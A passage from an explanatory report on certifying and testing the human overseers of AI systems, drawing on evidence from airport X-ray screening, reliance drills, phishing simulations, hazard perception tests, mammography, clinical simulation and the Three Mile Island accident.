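The highest numbers come from the last half-year, when no screener had seen enough insertions to reach 0.9. By then the average detection rate had risen and screeners differed less from one another, so luck accounted for more of the remaining variation. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent.

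Reliability matters less when an employer only wants to know whether someone meets a fixed threshold. If an overseer catches 80 per cent of 214 planted faults, their true catch rate for such faults is probably between 75 and 85 per cent, even if colleagues have similar scores. A test this long is much more practical than it would be in a simulator, because the overseer keeps working throughout.

### Images that give themselves away

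Screeners have said that they sometimes spot an inserted threat because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters. They used 600 images that the software had produced at an airport. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay at an odd angle; one bomb, for example, was tilted in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt lay flat.

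The researchers then had 83 screeners search for threats in these pictures and in others that had none. Weapons that passed through objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the weapon before noticing what is wrong with it. Weapons at an odd angle were easier to find. They appeared in nearly one picture in six, and the researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7.

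That distortion is small, and the choice of bag mattered much more. The software often put weapons into nearly empty trays, where any object is easy to see, although a smuggler would presumably choose a full suitcase. When the researchers left out the simplest pictures, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

An employer of AI overseers should therefore worry more about where a planted error appears than about whether it looks slightly odd. Errors in short, simple cases will inflate everyone's scores. Reusing the same errors can also give the test away. The rising scores that Buser and colleagues found may mean that screeners got better, or that they had come to recognise the images, and the records don't distinguish between the two. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its image library each year, which may not have been enough.

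### Rare faults and tests full of them

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered artificial pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Some of those misses happened because people who press "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start to press it too soon. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But in later experiments with harder, baggage-like pictures, people still missed more of the rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is therefore worth having on an overseer's screen, but it won't prevent every miss.

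Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, confirmed the effect in professional screeners with a laboratory study that varied how often threats appeared. It occurs mostly because screeners adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a threat, not because they lose sensitivity.

A simulator test with frequent faults will therefore overstate detection at work. Comparing d′ in the two settings doesn't reliably correct for this, because d′ relies on impressions of harmless pictures and pictures with a threat having the same spread. In X-ray searches, the spread seems to be larger for pictures with a threat. Buser recommends a related measure, d_a, which allows for the difference. Other researchers have found that a ratio of 0.6 between the two spreads (harmless to threat) fits X-ray searches.

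Suppose a candidate catches 90 per cent of faults in the simulator with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, then becomes more reluctant to raise alarms at work, so that the false alarm rate falls to 1 per cent. With a ratio of 0.6, the detection rate falls to about 74 per cent. The candidate's ability hasn't changed and the share of missed faults has more than doubled, but d′ rises from 2.56 to 2.98. An employer who looked only at d′ would conclude that the candidate was better at the job than in the test.

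It makes sense to use a simulator to check that candidates can recognise each kind of fault, and hidden items to measure how often they catch them when faults are rare. If hidden items are impractical, at least one long part of the simulator test should contain very few faults, and candidates shouldn't know which part it is.

### Whether insertions keep people alert

Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans partly because screeners miss more weapons when they seldom see them. If an AI overseer meets a real fault only once in five shifts, planting faults at the airport's rate would bring the total to about six a shift, and the overseer would get immediate feedback on nearly all of them.

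Wolfe's later experiments give the best reason to expect a benefit. Several attempts to make people readier to report rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. The effect lasted between bursts, when people had no feedback.

The airport records can't show whether insertions make screeners more alert. Detection rates rose over the four years, but every screener was shown inserted weapons, and experience, training and better recruitment could also explain the rise. A fair trial would randomly assign screeners to different insertion rates and compare how many real weapons they found on undercover testers. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who caught more inserted weapons did better in such undercover tests. This supports using the score to measure performance, but it doesn't show that insertions improve alertness.

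Insertions could even do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only artificial threats may read the message "no artificial threat present" as meaning the bag is safe. An AI overseer could likewise get into the habit of assuming that a flagged output is safe once it turns out not to be a test. Airports counter this with the undercover tests, which use real threats that the machine can't reveal to be tests.

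The decline in performance that insertions are meant to counter may also be smaller than people assume, at least over short periods. The EU limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes because it expects performance to decline. In Buser's laboratory study, one group of screeners worked for an hour without a break and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Both groups maintained their performance, though their criterion for reporting a threat shifted over time, and longer sessions may have been more stressful.

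Buser also reports a four-month field study in which airport screeners worked from a separate room for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate fell with time only when they had to check many images per minute. Screeners differed markedly in performance and in how long they wanted to work. Buser suggests that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes would be reasonable. Neither study supports shifts close to the length of Aurora's 12 hours. Hidden items spread across a whole shift would show an employer when people start to miss things.

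### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes hidden tests, called *reliance drills*, for people who use AI. An employer deliberately makes an AI system's output worse to see whether the user notices. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following the system's advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone.

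Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' emails. The drill has five steps:

1. **Choose the error.** Doctors are usually reliable on medical facts, so any mistake that could harm a patient's health makes the draft worse than the doctor's own reply.
2. **Assess the risk.** The email system blocks sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent answer.
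3. **Run the drill.** In perhaps one email in a thousand, a hidden instruction makes the system include a small piece of wrong medical information. If the doctor tries to send it, the employer flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant.
4. **Look for side effects.** The employer debriefs doctors and checks that the drill hasn't harmed anyone, damaged morale or made doctors distrust sound drafts.
5. **Correct the problem.** A doctor who misses the error gets a warning, and one who keeps missing errors takes a course. If many doctors fail, the employer changes the procedure or stops using the system.

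The plan is sensible, but one email in a thousand is too few to judge an individual. A doctor who sends 50 replies a day would meet about 11 planted errors a year. Someone who catches 90 per cent of them would still have a 69 per cent chance of missing at least one and being flagged. The airport needed 214 insertions to make decisions about one person, which would take 214,000 emails at one per thousand. Results from 200 such doctors, covering about 2,200 planted errors a year, would give a good estimate for the whole group.

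Letting the AI system write its own errors also makes the drill hard to control, because the examiner doesn't know in advance how serious or obvious the mistake will be. When Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user, it gave a wrong answer about a heart sound with a short, confident explanation. This method takes little effort, but it is safer to have an expert write or approve each error.

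Experts should also check that each planted error really is an error. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy from AI suggestions. The researchers had secretly made ten of the suggestions impossible and counted how many of them each person used. One was "screwing in loose screws", but a paperclip can arguably tighten the small screws in a pair of glasses. Such a mistake is harmless with paperclips, but a doctor who gets a warning for accepting a defensible treatment will stop taking the drills seriously.

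### When a live drill is too dangerous

Hunter and colleagues advise against live drills where an employer can't be confident of stopping the error in time. They are most wary of work with time pressure, irreversible decisions or few fail-safes. They argue that an AI system should never mislead its user in nuclear command and control, so drills there must take place in a separate training environment. For military operators, they suggest long training sessions that imitate the tedium of a real watch.

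AESIA's guidance is stricter and rules out forced errors in live use. The email example is a reasonable exception because every reply passes through a point where the employer can block it, and a moving car has no such point. An employer could still send a remote assistant a recorded scene that looks like a live request, so that no car would act on the answer. The main risk is that a real car would have to wait while the assistant answers, which the employer could reduce by avoiding busy periods.

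### What happened when researchers planted errors

No organisation appears to have published results from a live reliance drill. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether students then start rejecting good advice, but no results have appeared yet.

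The closest evidence comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, in which primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 participants failed to adequately address the errors. The simulation closely resembles Hunter and colleagues' example and suggests that many people would miss errors in a first drill. It doesn't show whether fewer would miss them in a second, and doctors may be more careful with their own patients than with invented ones.

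Drills could also make people too suspicious. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI system and induced errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its output. People who saw more errors used the system less. That is sensible when the system is unreliable, but planted errors make a system seem less reliable than it is. If it fails on 1 per cent of outputs and the employer plants faults in another 3 per cent, the overseer sees four times as many faults as the system produces.

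Whether this is a problem depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Airports want screeners to be more willing to stop a bag, since a needless search takes only a few minutes, but a doctor who starts rejecting correct diagnoses may harm patients. An employer should record false alarm rates before the drills begin, tell staff how often the system really fails, and plant fewer faults if people start rejecting too much correct output.

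Hunter and colleagues also worry that staff will be anxious about being tricked, or will switch to AI tools that the employer can't monitor. Keeping the existence of drills secret would probably make both problems worse. The screeners in the airport study knew that the machine was testing them but didn't know when a test would come.

### What fake phishing emails did to behaviour

Many employers already run hidden tests by sending staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. Hunter and colleagues model reliance drills on these exercises, which researchers have studied on a much larger scale than any test of AI users.

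Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, through eight monthly phishing tests. They randomly assigned staff to see one of four kinds of training page if they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error message. Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Having recently completed the annual security course made no detectable difference.

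The wording of the fake email affected how many people clicked far more than the training did. Under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. An employer who sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could report a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Planted AI errors will also vary in how easy they are to spot, so an employer who wants to measure progress has to give randomly chosen groups the same errors in different orders, as Ho and colleagues did with their emails.

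Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Passing a few tests was also weak evidence of safety. About 10 per cent of staff clicked in the first month, but 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth. If everyone had been equally likely to click, roughly two-thirds would have done so by then. Some people were therefore more likely to click than others, but the failures were too widespread for the hospital to solve the problem by identifying and retraining a gullible few.

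Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with 14,000 employees in which staff who received phishing training did worse than untrained staff. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up to that trial by the same team, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they failed again. Training may help simply by reminding people that phishing exists.

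Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees to see whether failing one test changes what a person does in the next (*Breaking Bad Email Habits*). People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute much of this gap to lasting differences between people, but they estimate that the click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

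People who saw a lesson page after clicking a test phishing email were more likely to fail the next test, possibly because clicking without consequences taught them that it was harmless. The effect was stronger when consecutive emails used similar tricks, and it largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or clearly explained how to report a suspicious message. A drill for AI overseers should likewise end with the overseer doing the right thing, such as rejecting the output and reporting it, and not just with a notice that they failed.

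These trials have two limits as evidence about hidden tests. The hospital's control group also received the fake emails, so the experiment tested the effect of the training page, not whether the fake emails themselves kept people alert. The second limit is that someone who never opens an email passes without detecting anything, whereas an overseer who has to approve or reject every output can't pass by ignoring it. In the university study, where the software tracked which messages were opened, people opened only 35 per cent of them.

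Colleagues can also warn each other about a test. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme that divided staff into 30 random groups, varied when it sent test emails and never sent anyone the same one twice. Employers could vary planted AI errors in the same way, especially in a small control room, where news of a test spreads in minutes.

Frequency may explain why hidden tests seem more promising at airports than in email. The average screener faced 345 insertions in six months, all testing the central task of the job, and got feedback every time. Hospital staff received eight test emails in eight months, and only those who clicked learned anything from them. One drill per thousand outputs is closer to the hospital's schedule, so employers should expect it to measure behaviour more than improve it. If they also want to keep overseers alert and can't safely plant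 more errors in live work, it would be worth testing a few minutes of recorded cases at the start of each shift, with frequent faults and immediate feedback.

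## Studies comparing test scores with performance on the job

Hidden test items give an employer a record of how people perform at work. Comparing that record with their certification scores is the most direct way to measure the test's *predictive validity*, which is how well its scores forecast later performance on the job. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, which is 0 if test scores are unrelated to job performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is likely to be about 0.4 standard deviations above average at work.

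The studies described here come from airport screening, mammography, driving and medicine, where organisations test many people and keep records of their work. None of the studies followed people who monitor AI systems.

### X-ray screeners

The X-Ray Object Recognition Test shows candidates 256 black-and-white X-ray images of bags for four seconds each. Half of the bags contain a gun or a knife. The test's designers chose weapons that everyone recognises so that untrained job applicants could take it. The difficulty comes from rotating the weapon, covering it with other objects and filling the bag.

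Schwaninger (2004), in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, reported correlations above 0.5 between this test and the detection of artificial threats inserted into normal work, but gave no sample size or method. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) found a lower correlation, 0.41, using 86 screeners and 17 months of inserted threats. A second test, which shows many kinds of banned item from an easy angle, had a higher correlation, 0.54. That test is closer to the job, because screeners have to know what banned items look like on an X-ray as well as pick them out.

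The screeners also took a multiple-choice test on their airport's security rules. Its correlation with the two image tests was only about 0.26, so someone who knows the rules well may still be poor at finding weapons.

These screeners were already on the job when they took the tests, so the results show that good screeners tend to score well. That is weaker evidence than testing applicants and then seeing who becomes good. The researchers had also developed the tests themselves. A separate American team gave federal screeners 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*). Those who did better were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint, which is encouraging for such a short test.

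Inserted threats are a kind of test. To see whether they predict the detection of real objects, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' results on them with 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport's auditors tried to get real banned items through in their baggage. The screeners found 79 per cent of these items. For each standard deviation by which a screener did better on inserted threats, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half. If an average screener finds 79 per cent of the items, one who is a standard deviation better on inserted threats finds about 85 per cent, and one who is a standard deviation worse finds about 72 per cent.

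Whether screeners found the item depended more on the difficulty of the covert test than on who took it. The odds of finding the item in the hardest tests were about one-eighth of those in the easiest, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of the easy items would find about half of the hard ones. Screeners also found a larger share of inserted threats than of real ones. An employer can therefore use scores on planted faults to help rank its overseers, but the scores probably overstate how many real faults the overseers will catch.

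Even the ranking is uncertain. Buser and colleagues cite earlier American work that found a correlation of 0.31 between results on inserted threats and results on covert tests in one data set, and no correlation in another.

### The American covert tests of 2015

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had gotten fake explosives or weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then patted them down missed a fake bomb taped to their back. The screeners had all been through the federal government's training and testing.

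This is strong evidence that a certificate did not guarantee detection at those checkpoints. If the 70 attempts were typical of what the testers could do, the true miss rate was between about 88 and 99 per cent, which is too high to pass under any plausible threshold.

The tests of certified screeners are weak evidence about whether certification helps. Nobody tested uncertified screeners for comparison or published the screeners' certification scores alongside the results. Even with those scores, the tests could hardly have shown whether high scorers did better, because almost everyone failed. The testers were also experts looking for weaknesses, and some of the failures involved searches by hand, which an image test doesn't cover.

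The gap between 4 per cent detection in the American tests and 79 per cent at the European airport is too wide to reflect the screeners' ability alone. The European figure includes only items in baggage, and that airport's auditors used easy hiding places as well as hard ones. An employer can get almost any detection rate from a covert test by changing its difficulty, so the rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

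Workplace culture may have mattered too. Peter Neffenger, who took over the American screening agency soon afterwards, told Congress that it had put too much emphasis on moving passengers through quickly. A simulator test without a queue wouldn't show that a screener who knows how to find a bomb can still miss it because a supervisor is worried about the queue.

Covert tests are also a poor way to judge individuals. At the European airport, each screener in the analysis had faced an average of about 2.5 of them in four years. A screener who finds 85 per cent of items has a 72 per cent chance of finding the items in both of two tests, and one who finds 72 per cent still has a 52 per cent chance. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2012), a newsletter from a Swiss centre that develops screener certification tests, recommends computer-based tests because covert tests are much harder to make reliable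 and consistent. The centre has an interest in that conclusion, but the probabilities above support it. Covert tests are better for checking a whole checkpoint, including its machines and procedures.

### Mammography readers

Breast screening resembles AI oversight because the people who read mammograms look at thousands of normal images to find a few cancers. In England, readers for the national screening programme take a yearly test called PERFORMS, a set of difficult cases with known answers.

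Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, matched the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real results. They divided the readers into four groups by how many cancers they found and how many women they recalled for further tests. Readers who found many cancers had significantly higher test scores than those who found few and recalled many healthy women.

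The relationship was weak, though. Judging from the reported statistics, the four groups account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in test scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2. Sorting people into four groups discards some information, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier regional study had found a strong correlation for cancer detection. The national result is a reason to be cautious about strong correlations from a single region or employer.

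An Australian study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a much higher correlation, but with a different outcome. The researchers followed 41 readers who took a test called BREAST, which typically has 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer. They compared how many cancers each reader found per 10,000 cases in the two years before the test and the two years after it.

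Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (a correlation of 0.69), but readers who correctly cleared more of the healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.53). The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of case, was almost unrelated to improvement (0.07).

The test seems to have picked out readers willing to call an image suspicious. Those who later found more cancers had caught 92.5 per cent of the cancers in the test but cleared only 66.5 per cent of the healthy cases, while the others had caught 85 per cent and cleared 83 per cent. Counting only the cancers found favours readers who call more images suspicious, because it leaves out the healthy women they recalled. An employer that checked its test only against the faults overseers catch at work might conclude that the best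 test is one that rewards false alarms.

The outcome was also very noisy. The typical reader examined about 3,800 cases a year and would find around 45 cancers in two years. With so few cancers, a reader whose true rate is 60 per 10,000 could easily appear to have a rate anywhere from 43 to 77 by chance alone. The readers who improved had started with a low rate and those who got worse had started with a high one, as happens when luck evens out. Such noise normally weakens a correlation, so a correlation of 0.69 is surprising, and someone should repeat the study with new readers before anyone relies on it.

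### Drivers

Hazard perception tests show people films of real traffic and measure how quickly they spot a developing danger. These tests have the best evidence linking scores to accidents, because governments test large numbers of drivers and record their crashes.

*Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) found that Queensland drivers who failed the test were 25 per cent more likely to crash in the following year than those who passed. The comparison allowed for age, sex and how much people drove, and left out crashes while parking or reversing. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 48 per cent. Because these drivers already held provisional licences, the researchers had crash records for those who failed as well as those who passed, which few studies of certification have.

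A 25 per cent increase in crash risk matters for a whole population of drivers but gives little information about any one driver. If 5 per cent of those who pass crash within a year, then 6.25 per cent of those who fail will crash, and nearly 94 per cent won't.

Repeated failure is a stronger warning. In New South Wales, *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) linked the test records of 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 with police reports of crashes. Those who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice were 83 per cent more likely to crash than those who passed first time. For drivers who had failed the practical driving test at least four times, the increase was 79 per cent. All the drivers had a licence by then, so a record of only their final results would not have shown this difference. Employers should keep the results of every attempt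 an overseer makes, and perhaps check the work of those who needed several attempts more closely.

Small studies can easily miss effects of this size. Before Britain introduced its hazard perception test, a small trial described in *Hazard perception testing* found signs of a link between test scores and accident records, but the link was not statistically significant.

### Clinicians

Medicine has the most studies that compare simulator scores with real work. Across 33 of them, with 1,203 health professionals, simulator scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with how clinicians behaved when treating patients and 0.44 with how long they took. The average correlation with patient outcomes was only 0.24, based on five studies, and the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.47.

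The lower figure makes sense, because a patient's recovery also depends on the illness, the nurses and luck. Similarly, an AI overseer may catch a fault too late for reasons beyond their control, or miss one that happens to do no harm. Comparing test scores with how overseers handle faults will give an employer a clearer answer than comparing them with accidents.

Most of the studies tested doctors in training, who probably differ more in skill than qualified staff do, and a wider range of skill raises the correlation. The figure of 0.51 may therefore be too high for overseers who have all passed the same course.

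The way researchers measure job performance can raise its correlation with test scores. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* reports a correlation of 0.51 between a simulated assessment and one with real patients. Candidates who passed the simulation had nearly eight times the odds of passing with patients. For example, if 50 per cent of those who failed the simulation passed with patients, about 89 per cent of those who passed it would do so. But assessors scored both assessments on the same form, and candidates knew they were being assessed both times. The study is good evidence that a simulation can replace an observed examination, but weaker evidence about how people work unobserved.

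The study closest to AI oversight concerns emergency doctors who must pick out a few severely injured patients and send them to a specialist trauma centre. For *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) built a 45-minute online simulation with 26 injured patients, half of them severely hurt, and ten other patients as distractions. They compared 38 doctors' results with the records of patients those doctors had treated.

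Across all 38 doctors, the ability to distinguish severe injuries from minor ones in the simulation was unrelated to the same ability in practice. Among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.76. The other doctors' records may have contained too few severe cases to measure their ability, or the simulation may not have worked for them. The researchers planned this split before they saw the results, which makes the finding more credible, but it comes from only part of a small group of volunteers.

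How readily the doctors transferred patients in the simulation was not significantly related to how readily they did so in practice, where they transferred a much smaller share. In the simulation, they transferred 84 per cent of the severely injured patients and 37 per cent of those with minor injuries. In practice, the typical doctor saw nine severely injured patients a year and transferred two, and saw 579 with minor injuries and transferred 15.

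Signal detection theory predicts this result when a test contains a far higher proportion of serious cases than the job does. Other things may have contributed, since a real transfer takes time and effort, and the researchers inferred the severity of the real injuries from recorded diagnoses, which the doctor may not have had when deciding. Even so, a hospital that used the simulated 84 per cent as a forecast would have been badly wrong.

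### Why validity is hard to estimate

Few of these studies tested people first and then waited. The table shows when the researchers measured performance at work.

| Test | People | Measure of real performance | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Ray Object Recognition Test | 86 screeners | Inserted threats | 17 months of work; order not reported | Correlation 0.41 |
| Inserted threats | 468 screeners | Covert tests | Within six months before or after | Odds 1.5 times higher per standard deviation |
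| BREAST | 41 mammography readers | Change in cancers found | Two years before against two years after | Correlation 0.69 with detection in the test |
| Queensland hazard perception test | New drivers | Crashes | Following year | 25% higher risk after failing |
| Trauma simulation | 38 emergency doctors | Transfers of injured patients | Mostly the preceding three and a half years | No overall correlation; 0.46 with high caseloads |

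The Queensland study is the only one in the table that measures job performance after the test. When the job record comes first, experience at work may have produced the test score, so the correlation can't show how well the test predicts later performance.

Test scores are hard to check against serious failures because such failures are so rare. To have a good chance of detecting the difference between a 5 per cent and a 6.25 per cent crash risk, researchers would have to follow about 5,300 people who passed and 5,300 who failed for a year. An employer like Waymo, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time, would have to check its test against something more frequent than accidents. Among drivers, scores on one hazard perception test predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving, according to *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers'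 hazard perception*. For overseers, the outcome could be how often they miss hidden test items.

People who fail a certification test usually never do the job, so nobody finds out how they would have performed. Those who pass have similar scores, which lowers the correlation. Suppose the correlation between test scores and competence is 0.5 among all candidates. Among those who pass, it is about 0.33 if only the top half pass and about 0.26 if only the top fifth do.

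Noisy records of job performance lower the correlation further. The standard formula multiplies the correlation by the square root of the job record's reliability. If that reliability were only about 0.33, as Hofer and Schwaninger found for cabin screeners, the correlation among the top half would fall from 0.33 to about 0.19. An employer could easily conclude that the test was nearly useless, even though it had worked well for choosing among the candidates. Detecting a correlation of 0.19 would take over 200 overseers.

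Researchers can run these calculations in reverse to estimate the original correlation. This is reasonable if they know how widely the scores of all candidates varied and how reliable the job record is. If they have to guess these values, the correction can make a weak correlation look strong.

People's performance also changes over time, which limits how well any test can predict it. Hofer and Schwaninger found a correlation of 0.75 between hold-baggage screeners' detection rates in the first eight months and the next eight. An afternoon's simulator test is unlikely to predict later performance better than eight months of actual work does.

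The test score can be noisy too, especially when scenarios are so long that only a few fit in the test. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, qualified anaesthesiologists handled simulated emergencies while two trained raters scored them. The researchers calculated that a reliability of 0.7 would take more than 20 scenarios per doctor, which implies a reliability of about 0.1 for a single scenario and about 0.3 for four. Doctors who did well in one emergency did not necessarily do well in another. Differences between raters were a smaller source of variation, so adding raters would hardly help. A test of AI overseers should therefore use many short scenarios rather than a few long ones, apart from any long stretch that tests vigilance.

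People behave differently when they know they are being tested. Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what someone can do when trying hard for a short time, from *typical performance*, what they do on an ordinary day. Employers mostly need typical performance, but a certification test measures maximum performance. Some people who do very well on the test may be careless at work, and adding test items will not identify them. Managers who know the scores can also distort the comparison, for instance by giving the best scorers easier shifts, so they should not see the scores until the study is over.

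Airlines and nuclear plants have several of these problems in an extreme form. Almost every candidate for an American reactor licence passes the operating test, and serious accidents are extremely rare, so there are hardly any failures to compare, either on the test or on the job. Their records of smaller errors would be more informative, just as records of heavy braking are for drivers.

### What a correlation of 0.2 or 0.5 is worth

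The practical value of a test depends on how well its scores correlate with job performance, how many candidates are already competent, and how many the employer can turn away. The table shows how many of every 100 people who pass would be competent overseers if half of all candidates would be competent, everyone takes the test once, and test scores and job competence both follow bell curves and have a positive linear relationship.

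| Share of candidates who pass | Chosen by lottery | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 53 | 57 |
| 50% | 50 | 56 | 67 |
| 20% | 50 | 61 | 78 |

When half of the candidates are competent and half pass, the competent share of those who pass has a simple formula, in which r is the correlation and the angle is in radians:

share competent = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

If test scores had a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, 56 per cent of the people hired would be competent. A correlation of 0.5 would raise this to 67 per cent, or 11 more competent people for every 100 hired. With a stricter threshold that only a fifth of candidates pass, the difference would be 17.

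A strict pass threshold excludes many competent people. To hire 100 people at a pass rate of 20 per cent, an employer has to test 500. About 250 of them would be competent, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and job performance, 172 of those would fail. Of the 100 people hired, 22 would not be competent, so a new overseer's work needs close checking in the first months, even after a good result.

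The figures look better if the candidates are well trained. If 90 per cent are competent before the test and half pass, the competent share among those who pass is 93 per cent when the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.2, and 97 per cent when it is 0.5. But when nearly everyone passes, selection can't improve the workforce much even with an excellent test, and most of the benefit has to come from preparing for it.

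### Whether certification reduces accidents

A test can predict who performs better without making a workplace safer. If an employer lets everyone retake it until they pass, the same people end up doing the job. A test could also reduce accidents because everyone studies for it, even if its scores are useless for telling good overseers from bad ones.

The Queensland result shows how modest the gain from selection can be. Suppose a fifth of candidates fail and are 25 per cent more likely to crash than those who pass. If an employer replaced all of them with people who had passed, and the difference in risk was the same at work, crashes would fall by about 5 per cent. That may well justify the cost of a short test, but most crashes would still happen.

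To find out whether certification itself works, researchers have to compare similar workplaces with and without it. Hardmeier and colleagues made a more limited comparison, between 101 screeners whom an airport had hired with the help of the X-Ray Object Recognition Test and 453 whom it had hired without it. After about a year at work, the first group did significantly better on the test of banned items, even after the researchers allowed for age and experience. However, the screeners were not randomly assigned to the groups. Those hired with the test were on average almost 14 years younger and had about one year of experience instead of nearly ten, and differences that large are hard to correct for. The study also measured performance on another image test, not detection at the checkpoint.

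For driving tests, there are plenty of accidents to count, but governments tend to change several rules at once, which makes the effect of a test hard to isolate. The University of Queensland's *Perception at the wheel* credits the state's graduated licensing scheme with a yearly fall of 13 per cent in crash rates among new drivers. The scheme includes a hazard perception test that the university's researchers developed. The test may explain some of the fall, but so could other parts of the scheme, safer cars or changes in how much young people drive. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving* cites an estimate that is more specific to the test, which is that Britain's version reduced some kinds of crash.

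Medical researchers have tried harder than those in other fields to show that simulation benefits patients, mostly by studying training. According to *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, some maternity units that trained their teams in simulators had fewer nerve injuries among newborns, but the improvements were not consistently statistically significant. The review concludes that evidence on deaths and serious complications is still limited by small studies, single-hospital designs and short follow-up. If hospitals struggle to show this benefit after decades of simulation, a new scheme for AI overseers shouldn't promise fewer accidents just because its test scores correlate well with job performance.

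An employer with several control rooms could run a fairer trial by introducing certification in stages and choosing at random which rooms go first. The rooms still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Accidents would be too rare to compare, so the trial would have to measure how many planted faults each room's staff missed and how many sound outputs they rejected. The planted faults should come from people who had no part in writing the test, because otherwise certified staff might do better only by recognising familiar examples.

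## What incident investigations show about trained operators

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure to find out what training and tests the operators had passed, whether these covered the failure, what the operators saw and did, and whether better preparation would have helped. In most of the cases below, the operators had passed everything their employer or regulator required.

### Failures outside the training

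Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

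Emergency pumps started automatically and replaced the lost water, but the operators throttled them. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and their training had taught them never to let it fill completely. They assumed a high level there meant plenty of water around the core, which was wrong because the tank was leaking at the top. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

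The operators held NRC licences and had trained on a simulator run by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The President's Commission on the accident found that nobody had programmed this simulator to reproduce the conditions the operators faced. It also found that the people who best understood the plant had little contact with those who trained its operators. According to Time's *Energy*, the commission concluded that the training met the NRC's rules but that the rules were "shallow".

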